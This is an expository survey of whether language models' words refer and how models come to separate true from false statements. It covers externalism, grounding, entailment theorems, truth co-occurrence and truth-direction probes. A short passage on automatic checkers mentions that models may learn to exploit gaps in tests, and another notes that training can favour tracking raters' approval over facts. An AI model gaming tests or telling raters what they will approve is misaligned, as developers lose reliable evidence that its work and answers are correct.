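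On Kripke's account, a chain of speakers connects people who use the name "Gödel" to Gödel himself. Somebody gave him the name, others picked it up, and each new speaker used it for the person the previous speaker had meant. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about ordinary nouns. Many English speakers know nothing that distinguishes an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" refers to beeches. It does so because of the word's history in her community and the experts she would defer to. Putnam also imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry,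 people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", but the word already refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

Engineers on each planet could train a model on identical texts, written before anyone knew chemistry, and end up with identical parameters. If externalism is right, one model's "water" would refer to H2O and the other's to XYZ, so nobody could discover what a model's words refer to from its activations alone. Externalism also offers a solution to the mirrored map problem. The learner's "east" refers to east because the people who wrote its training text used the word for that direction, even if the learner can't tell which way that is.

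### Does a model inherit reference?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start from a contrast based on Putnam. Some ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A friend called Luke texts you the same sentence. His only information about the logician Peano comes from one very short article, which was wrong. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result, but the ants haven't said anything.

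Now suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Luke has an advantage over the ants because his use of the name goes back to Peano through other speakers, whether or not he has met Peano or knows much about him. The model's use seems to go back to Peano too. In reply to arguments like the one about the octopus, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the training text consists of forms *with a history*, and that this history can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no way of learning about it.

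Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that a model's words refer. Their case depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. Membership might require making the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but models are best at learning connections between words. It might also require an intention. The more plausible candidate is an implicit intention to use the word as others do, which small children seem to have. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke uses "Peano" intending to name the man who proved incompleteness, and still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have the implicit intention, and cite the philosopher Gary Ostertag, who develops the case that models don't.

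They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to send sensible messages, and most people would say that his words refer to things outside the chamber. But Izzy is human, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!" Readers may think his words refer to things because they assume he wants something, and it is in doubt whether a model wants anything.

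Koch goes further and argues that models' words refer even though he assumes that models have no mental states, at least not of the human kind. He argues that reference doesn't require the intentions they may lack. On his view, a model inherits the reference of a name from its training text, because training leads it to use the name as the text does. He extends this account from names to a much wider class of words. His claim is about what the words refer to, not what the model means by them.

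*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects this account of inheritance by comparing training to counting how often philosophers write "and". Kant's sentences can serve as data for the count, which would be the same if Kant had meant nothing by them. Training likewise uses internet posts only as data about which words follow which, so it doesn't pass on names the way one speaker passes them to another.

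This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a count of "and" preserves almost nothing of what Kant wrote, whereas a model preserves a great deal of how people use names. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that reference can survive a purely mechanical process as long as it preserves the right features of the original. For example, a photocopier responds only to marks on a page, but its copy of a page about Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare.

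*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces reference to the designers' intentions instead. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display "The temperature is 70.3 F" can be true because people designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers. This account fits an assistant better than a bare model. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams building the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. They say it would be odd if only the chatbot's words meant anything.

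### Names that a model invents

Inheritance can't explain how a name refers if nobody has used it before. Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem for bibliotechnism, their term for the view that a language model is a technology for passing on culture, like a library or a printing press, and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, any meaning in the model's output must therefore come from what people meant.

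Lederman and Mahowald first argue that new sentences are not a problem for this view. Imagine a program that changes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" to "Plato was born in 1564" by swapping the name. Perhaps nobody has ever written the second sentence, but it is meaningful and false, because its words come from people and the program keeps the structure of the original. If a program picked words at random and happened to form a sentence, Lederman and Mahowald would say that it meant nothing. Language models are more like the name-swapping program, because their output is intelligible only if their training text was.

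Then they asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although nobody had used it for him before. In a harder case they describe, a model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then describes them. The training text can't have used those names for the parts, because the parts didn't exist yet.

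Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give the new names their reference:

- **Raters' intentions.** Training on people's ratings might connect a model's words to human goals, but they expect that models without such training could also invent names successfully.
- **Designers' intentions.** These run into the problem of the two teams.
- **The user's intentions.** A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the reply would seem just as meaningful.
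- **The reader's intentions.** They find this the most promising option, but it may give meaning to too much. If a frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain", and made it only on nights before rain, people could use it to predict the next day's weather, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

The puzzle is easy to solve if models have intentions, since people introduce new names by intending them to refer to something. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count the puzzle as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the undemanding sense used by interpretationism. On this view, a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well, whether or not it is conscious.

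The evidence is only as strong as the impression that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to the view that it doesn't, but that most of a model's text is still meaningful. The description around the name uses existing words that inherit their reference, and it may be enough for a reader to identify Robespierre. A claim can also be false when a name in it refers to nobody. Suppose a model's output attributes a 1987 history of Burundi to a made-up author. The author's name refers to nobody, but if "history", "Burundi" and "1987" have their usual meanings, the claim that such an author exists is false.

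### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, can be about anything beyond text without depending on someone to interpret them. They argue that the states can, and that the words these states help to produce then have meaning of their own. The paper's title echoes Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

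They find that researchers use "grounding" for five things:

- *Referential grounding* connects a representation to what it stands for, such as "dog" to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to perceptions or movements represented in the same system, such as the look of a dog.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is the process by which speakers make sure they understand each other.
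- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. Harnad's solution was sensorimotor grounding, but connecting the word "dog" to an inner picture leaves open what makes the picture about dogs. Connecting it to other words or to a database raises the same question about those words or the database. Two speakers can work out what they both mean by "dog" only if they already have representations that mean something. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but does not agree that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the problem.

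Their account of referential grounding comes from theories of mental representation that draw on biology. An internal state must meet two conditions:

1. Information: it carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
2. Selection: evolution, learning or training has preserved it *because* it carries that information.

The selection condition makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why they still exist. Some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Smoke also carries information about fire, but it has no such function, so smoke without fire is not a mistake. If a model's states have functions of this kind, they can be wrong even if no reader notices. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have grounded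 states, because grounding depends on their function.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a text-only model can easily meet the information condition. People who live in the world wrote its training text, and what they wrote depends partly on how things are. Most people have never come into contact with enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because of what others have told them, and a model also gets its information from other people's words.

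The selection condition is harder to meet, because the immediate task in pre-training is only to predict the next token. One argument is that post-training can meet it. Developers often train assistants to give accurate answers, and accuracy depends on the world. If this training preserves an internal state because it helps the model answer accurately, the state acquires the function of tracking the relevant facts.

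Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone may be enough in some areas. People can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways, so keeping track of the situation may be more efficient for a model than memorising the descriptions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found patterns in its activations that represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using its record of the board, which training had presumably preserved because it helped with prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that games are a special case, with fixed pieces and strict rules, and that most text offers no such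 clear signal.

Because they require a history, they accept that if a randomly initialised model happened to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one, its states would represent nothing, even though it would give the same answers. Even a short period of training could begin to change that.

### Why images and bodies are not enough

On this account, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for grounding, and having one isn't enough. Text-only models can meet both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, to show why access to more than text isn't sufficient. CLIP's states carry information about the world because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. But it is doubtful that training only on matching the two selects for states that track the things in the pictures.

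They say something similar about SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model, so the robot body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. By contrast, developers trained RT-2 to turn images and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training plausibly selects for states that carry information about the objects the robot handles. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now systems that, like RT-2, connect perception, action and success during training.

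### How much does this kind of grounding show?

Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that models understand language, know what they mean or have any conception of truth or falsity. Neurons that represent edges don't understand edges either. This answers a comment under their post that objects that a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding it. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, asks how a model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature. People also tune its internal states for successful behaviour. The account can allow that such a device represents temperature, but then even very simple systems can have this kind of representation, and having it brings them no closer to grasping what truth is.

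Other critics object to the role given to post-training. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could determine whether a model's states are about anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters. A complex system can produce remarkable output that means nothing, and even a simple animal can have states that represent its surroundings. This is a fair answer to Grindrod, but Lederman and Mahowald make a stronger related point, that text from models without post-training seems just as meaningful. One could answer them with the argument from pre-training, but only in the limited areas where that argument works.

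The argument from post-training has a more serious problem. Raters reward answers that they *believe* are accurate. If they share a mistake, a state that tracks what they will approve earns more reward than one that tracks the facts. So it is unclear whether training gives the state the function of tracking facts or approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a footnote that philosophers' traditional worries about exactly what a state represents are misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That may be right for neurons that detect edges, but the difference between what is true and what people will accept is central to the dispute about language models.

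Someone might also object that only living organisms can have grounded states. But on the theory of functions that Coelho Mollo and Millière use, functions can come from learning during an individual's life as well as from natural selection, so a critic needs to explain why only a living thing's learning can produce them. One possible reason is that an organism's mistakes can harm it, while a model's mistakes matter only because developers choose to penalise them.

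### What images, search and code change

Many sceptical arguments assume that a model learns only from text. This was true of the models Bender and Koller discussed in 2020, but not of the assistants of 2026.

Images weaken the octopus and dictionary arguments, which depend on a learner that has only words. A photograph is more than another description, because it can show a kennel that nobody thought to mention. Search weakens the arguments less, since it mostly returns more text that people wrote. It does make a model's answer depend on recent events, which Shanahan accepted as a form of access to external reality. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, adding a search tool to a finished model is like adding SayCan's robot body, and gives the model's states no new functions. On the same account, training a model to use search can give its states new functions if the training rewards searches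 that lead to correct answers.

Code is unusual because the thing described is itself text, so a model can have a program in its input, whereas it can never have Burundi there. If the model says that the program prints 7, it can run the program to check. In this small domain, the model isn't limited to defining words by other words, as in Harnad's dictionary, because some words describe things that it can inspect and test. It is less clear whether the grounded states belong to the language model, to the whole system of model and tools, or to a process that extends over many steps, a question that Coelho Mollo and Millière raise.

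### What automatic checkers change

Automatic checkers help with the problem about raters, because the result of running code doesn't depend on what raters believe. If a model's states help it write code that passes tests, there is more reason to think they track how the code behaves than human approval. This evidence isn't conclusive, because tests can have gaps that a model may learn to exploit.

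Machine-checked proofs are a more striking example. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of truth values for the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as *The New York Times* reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Computer scientists had based many results on the hypothesis, so a system that could only repeat what experts usually write would not have refuted it.

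This weakens Shanahan's premise that a model has nothing outside itself to check its words against, at least for systems that use a checker or learn from its results. It also counts against the idea that a model's output can be right only in the sense that people approve of it, because Lean's result on a proof doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the conclusion.

Using Lean to check proofs does not refute Searle's argument. Lean applies formal rules to symbols, much as Searle does in his Chinese room, and he would say the same of a model that uses Lean. People must also make sure that the formal statement in Lean expresses the hypothesis. Proof checking does not meet the objection of Floridi and colleagues either, who think that meaning requires experience and a community whose members hold one another accountable for what they say.

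Mathematics is also a poor guide to how words refer in other subjects. Kripke's chain leads back to a man whom people met and named, but people can't encounter numbers that way, and philosophers disagree about how words for numbers refer. A correct proof in Lean therefore doesn't have to show how the word "Burundi" connects to Burundi. No program can check most everyday claims about places and people the way Lean checks a proof, so for these a model still depends mainly on what people have written, including their mistakes.

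## How could predicting text teach a model to tell true from false?

Pre-training doesn't reward truth directly, but a model could learn to tell true statements from false ones if this helped it predict text. It would help if what people write next depended on whether what they had just written was true. Researchers have proved theorems about what a learner could and could not infer from this dependence.

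### What tests in code reveal

Bender and Koller, who proposed the octopus thought experiment, also imagined a system that learns a programming language by reading code without running it. One reply is that code often contains tests, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". The assertion stops the program if x does not equal 3. Programmers usually write tests that they expect to pass, so the text contains hints about the values of expressions.

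Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such hints are enough for a perfect learner with unlimited data. They use three definitions:

- The *denotation* of an expression e in a context κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧, is its value there. The context is the text on either side of it.
- An *assertion oracle* correctly answers any question of the form "Do e and e′ have the same value in context κ?" It stands in for everything that tests in an endless supply of code could reveal.
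- A learner *emulates* a class of languages if it can turn any expression into a representation after finitely many questions to the oracle, without being told which language in the class it faces. A second program, with no access to the oracle, must then be able to tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context.

The value of a statement is true or false, so a learner that succeeded could sort statements by comparing them with "True".

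The positive result covers *strongly transparent* languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is always 8. To represent an expression, the learner goes through a fixed list of all possible strings and uses the oracle to check each one until it finds a string with the same value. It then stores that string's position in the list. The search always ends because the expression itself is in the list. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value.

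The negative result concerns languages in which context matters. For example, a language might consist of short programs that define a function, leq(), which checks whether a number n is less than M. Each program states its own n, but M is a hidden constant of the language, which may be any whole number or infinity. If M is infinite and the learner asks whether leq() equals True for various values of n up to 1,000, the answer is always yes. The answers would be the same if M were 1,001, so the learner must store the same representations in both cases. But for n = 2,000, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second, so the learner will be wrong about one of them. However many questions it asks before stopping, it will be wrong for some value of M.

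The oracle gives the learner more information than any real text could, which makes this result stronger. But Merrill and colleagues also require the learner to make no errors across infinitely many contexts. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the range in which M might lie. A learner who could observe the world would face the same problem. Someone who ran the programs for every n up to 1,000 couldn't rule out M = 1,001. The theorem therefore supports the octopus argument less than it seems to.

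In these formal languages, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text, while in natural language the truth of "It is raining" depends on the weather. Merrill and colleagues expect such differences to make learning harder, but they say they have not proved anything about natural languages. According to *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), models trained only on expressions from a strongly transparent logic, where an expression's meaning does not depend on context, learned to compare and evaluate them consistently. The models did substantially worse when the researchers removed the transparency and kept everything else the same.

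### Reading entailment from probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, anyone who knew the exact probability of every text could work out which sentences entail which others.

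Their simplest case has speakers who pick at random, with equal chances, from all the sentences they believe. A speaker who has just said that John has at least two cats also believes that he has at least one, so she is as likely to say that next as to repeat herself. But some speakers who say that John has at least one cat think he has exactly one, and they will never add that he has at least two. So x entails y if and only if

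p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

People don't talk like this. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, speakers try to be informative without wasting words. After "I have two cats", few people would add "I have a cat". In Merrill and colleagues' second model, a sentence becomes more likely the more new information it gives the listener, and less likely the more effort it costs. For these speakers, x entails y if and only if

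p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares saying y twice with saying it once and stopping. The two are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

Nobody knows these exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would require about 10^10 sentences, roughly as many as in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10^17. A model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test also needs p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice. This rarely happens in text, so training does little to make a model's estimate of p(yy) accurate.

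In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The score distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally did better on standard collections of sentence pairs. But the models mostly gave higher probabilities to sentences that followed from the preceding text, whereas the theory predicts lower probabilities because speakers avoid sentences that follow from what they have said. The predicted direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or".

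The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory predicts. In samples from books, news, reviews and other sources, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. The researchers estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. Most of the redundant sentences were repetitions, summaries or conclusions. For example, a reviewer who complained about finding a lemon in his beer then added that it was a lemon and not an orange.

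So the models' probabilities reflect relations of meaning, but not for the reason the theorem gives. The researchers also needed pairs of sentences that people had labelled to find out which way to read the score. A more general theorem from 2022 avoids the assumption about redundancy. If every difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text, an ideal predictor's probabilities determine all relations of meaning. But the proof gives no method for finding them.

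Another limitation is that a learner could know every entailment between sentences and still not know which premises are true. "Frodo lives in the Shire" entails "Someone lives in the Shire", but neither is true of the actual world. The theorems also assume that speakers say what they believe, and those beliefs may be false.

### Reliable and unreliable passages

Labels on false statements would help a model learn to tell true from false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a detector that must eventually judge correctly whether a model's output goes beyond a set of correct statements. Learning to do this from correct examples alone is as hard as working out the whole set from those examples, which is often impossible. The detector can always succeed eventually if it also gets incorrect examples labelled as incorrect. Most text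 has no such labels, so a language model needs a substitute for them.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that the surrounding text can teach a model to tell true from false. According to their truth co-occurrence hypothesis, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat.

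Suppose half of all documents are reliable and contain only right answers. In the other half, each answer is picked at random from ten options, one of which is right. Each document states the capital of France and then Churchill's nationality. Taken alone, either answer has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 chance of being right. If the first answer is right, the chance that the document is reliable rises to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. If the first answer is wrong, the document must be unreliable.

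| First statement | Chance that the document is reliable | Chance that the second statement is right |
|---|---|---|
| ignored | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| true | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| false | 0 | 0.10 |

A model that ignores the first statement has an average penalty, −log p, of at least 1.68 on the second answer. A model that takes into account whether the first statement is true can reduce this to 1.29. Training to lower the penalty therefore favors keeping track of which statements are true, even without labels for truth.

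Ravfogel and colleagues derive a general formula for how much a model's average penalty falls if it can distinguish reliable documents from unreliable ones without error. If a share ρ of documents is reliable and the number of possible answers is very large, the average penalty falls by −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). This reduction is greatest, at about 0.69, when half the documents are reliable. It is only about 0.06 when 99% are reliable.

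It is less clear how well real text fits the hypothesis. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation would be labelled "certainly false" even though the sentence may be true. The result therefore shows that denied events tend to appear in the same articles, but it doesn't show that false statements do.

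### A one-layer model that learns to separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer language model to see how a network might use such a pattern. Each training text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One example is "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British", where each phrase is a single token. Either both attributes are correct or both are random. True and false texts use the same words, so the model can't tell them apart by style.

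In the simplest version of the model, the computation runs roughly as follows.

1. The first subject calls up the attribute that the model has stored for it. "Capital of France" adds a pattern for "Paris" to the activations.
2. The attribute that actually appears in the text subtracts its own pattern. If the text gives "Paris", the two patterns cancel. If it gives "Rome", both "Paris" and "minus Rome" remain. Something similar happens with the patterns for subjects.
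3. The list of activations is therefore longer, in the geometrical sense, after a false statement than after a true one.
4. A normalisation step, which most language models also have, divides the whole list by its length. This shrinks the other numbers more after a false statement. An entry of 1, for instance, becomes about 0.7 if the list has length 1.4, but 0.5 if it has length 2.
5. Larger numbers at the output mean more confident predictions. After "Paris", the model strongly expects "British". After "Rome", it spreads its probability over more answers.

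The shrinking also makes truth easy to read from the activations, because a probe can check whether one of these numbers is above or below a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no such dividing line exists in this simple model without the normalisation step.

They then trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of the texts true. Within about 1,000 batches of training examples, the model had memorised the facts. It then predicted the correct second attribute with high confidence, even after a false first one. True and false texts separated abruptly in its activations, but only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, its predictions after false statements became less confident. The order makes sense, since a model must store "Paris" before it can detect that "Rome" is the wrong answer. When every training text was true, the separation didn't appear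 in the fully trained model.

Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Llama 3 8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the model might instead have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers without tracking truth in general. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies saved during training, memorisation again rose quickly, while a probe's ability to tell true contexts from false ones grew more slowly. But the two phases overlapped, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produced the separation in this model. They present their mechanism as one possible way for a model to learn to separate true from false. A further question is whether large models contain a general truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements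 separate.

Training does not always move a model steadily towards truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the OLMo 3 models saved during training and gave them examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested the models on misleading claims, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, which sounds false but is true. Performance on these claims jumped up and down as training went on, but scores on common tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which one the model uses.

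### Truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed an earlier hypothesis in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They argue that a model can learn to group authors by the features they share. The BBC and *The New York Times*, for example, cover different stories but both write in a formal style and agree on certain facts. A model that treats such sources as one kind of author, or "persona", can apply what it learns about truthfulness on one topic to another.

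They tested this on Alpaca, an early assistant, using questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe could predict from the question alone, before the model had written anything, whether the answer would be truthful. It scored about 65% on a measure that allows for the unequal numbers of truthful and untruthful answers, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. The result suggests that the model had already represented what sort of author would fit the question.

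Further training gave stronger evidence. After Alpaca was trained on truthful answers to some of the questions, its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. A model can't learn about climate from the fact that blood type doesn't affect personality, so the training seems to have changed something more general than its store of facts. Training on ordinary trivia brought no improvement.

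Part of the gain may come from the test, however, because many of its questions contain a false assumption and a model can do well by learning to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a gain within the margin of error. Untruthful training still lowered the score to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues also used a made-up arithmetic setting to test whether the grouping of authors matters. Each operation had a true and a false meaning, so 3 and 2 might give 5 under one and 1 under the other. In the first version, two authors were mostly right about every operation and two were mostly wrong. In the second, each author was right about different operations, so there was no truthful group. Probes could predict whether a model's answer would be truthful in the first version, but did so less well in the second.

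This hypothesis is compatible with the one-layer model. Style can help a model recognise a reliable author, but Ravfogel and colleagues show that a model can do this without using style if it has memorised enough facts to check the author's earlier statements.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. A model may therefore have learned which sources people trust and still favor a claim because it is repeated.

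### Missing facts and shared mistakes

Judging how reliable an author is doesn't give a model facts that nobody wrote down. The one-layer model detects a false statement by comparing it with a stored fact, so it can't detect one if it hasn't stored the relevant fact. A model can work out some unwritten facts from written ones, such as the sum of two numbers that nobody has added before. But if no text gives someone's birthday or implies it, knowing that a document is reliable doesn't help the model choose between 3 March and 4 March, and such gaps are one source of hallucination.

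Learning to track authors' reliability also cannot correct mistakes that reliable authors share. In the example with two kinds of document, unreliable authors scatter their errors over many answers, while reliable ones agree. Suppose that all the reliable documents give the same wrong answer to the second question. A model that ignores the first statement will give this wrong answer a probability of 0.55. After a true first statement, a model that tracks reliability will give it 0.92, and the right answer less than 0.01. A model that is better at recognising reliable authors will therefore predict their shared mistake more confidently.

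*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) shows why it matters whether errors are consistent with one another. Krestnikov trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how a model divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones his program could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% probability.

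When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49% of the time, so it had no preference for the truth. Models with up to three billion parameters showed the same pattern, at about 55% to 57% for random errors and about 50% for a consistent rule. Krestnikov first proposed that models prefer the truth because complicated falsehoods are harder to compress. He withdrew this explanation when better measurements showed that models did not reject false rules more strongly as the rules became more complicated. Models also slightly preferred the truth to one false rule, for reasons he could not establish.

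His models had no information about who wrote each solution. If they had, they might have learned to separate people who follow the false rule from people who don't, but this wouldn't show which group was right. In the other experiments, the researchers decided what to call true. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with most experts in the field, and in the one-layer model the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject.

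These definitions usually pick out the truth, because people who look at the same world tend to agree when they are right and make different mistakes when they are wrong. When the definitions pick out a falsehood instead, a model needs another way to find the mistake, such as a calculation, a conflict with other things it has learned, or a program that checks its answer.

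## What happens inside models when they read true and false statements?

Ravfogel and colleagues built a one-layer model that learned to separate true texts from false ones, but they had designed its training texts to encourage this. Researchers use probes to find out whether large models trained on ordinary text do the same. A probe that worked on new topics would show that something in the activations differs reliably between true and false statements. It would not show that the probe detects truth itself, because true statements also tend to be more familiar, more probable and more widely believed than false ones.

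### How researchers build and test a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a now-standard method in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran a model on 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and saved the activations at the full stop in every layer. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, and since every sentence ends with the same token, any difference in the activations must come from the earlier words. They trained a probe on 70% of the statements and tested it on the rest, then on other kinds of statement.

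The simplest probe subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. The result is a truth direction. In this made-up example, each list of activations has only two numbers:

| Statement | Label | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Munich is in Germany | true | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia | false | (1, 4) | −2 |
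| Munich is in Greece | false | (1, 2) | 0 |
| "Gato" means "cat" | none | (4, 5) | 3 |
| "Gato" means "house" | none | (2, 4) | 0 |

The true examples average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 3), so the truth direction is the difference, (2, −1), and a statement's score is twice its first number minus its second. The two averages score 4 and −1, and the probe classifies a statement as true if it scores above the midpoint, 1.5. It classifies the four labelled statements correctly, but this proves little because those statements were used to compute the direction. It also classifies the two translations correctly, which is the more important test because none of the labelled examples were about Spanish.

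Real lists are much longer. Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. With so many numbers, a probe might find a pattern unrelated to what the model has learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, checked this by giving the same model random parameters and training probes on statements about animals. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and getting everything backwards gives 0. On new statements, the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 when the model had its real parameters.

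### The first truth directions

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a probe can find such a direction without labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to assign the two statements probabilities p and q that make

(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

as small as possible. The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1, and the second when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But nothing in the formula mentions truth. The probe could find any property that a statement has exactly when its negation lacks it, such as being what most people believe. Someone also has to decide which of the two groups it finds is the true one.

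In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark again used labeled statements, and tested how well a truth direction found on one subject works on others. A probe trained only on comparisons between numbers distinguished correct from incorrect Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy in both Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B (results collected in Garg, *How High Is 0.6?*, 2026).

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on the activations. When they added the truth direction while a model processed a false statement, the model became more likely to label the statement true. Subtracting the direction while it processed a true statement had the opposite effect. So something along this direction affects how the model labels statements, but it may not be truth alone. Bao and colleagues point out that probes often pick up properties that merely accompany the one researchers are looking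 for. Adding or subtracting the direction would change those properties too.

### Why probes failed on "not"

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested the kind of probe that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on true and false statements. Probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on the same sentences with "not" added. Anyone who knows that "Paris is in France" is true also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false, so the probes had apparently detected something that accompanies truth only in affirmative sentences.

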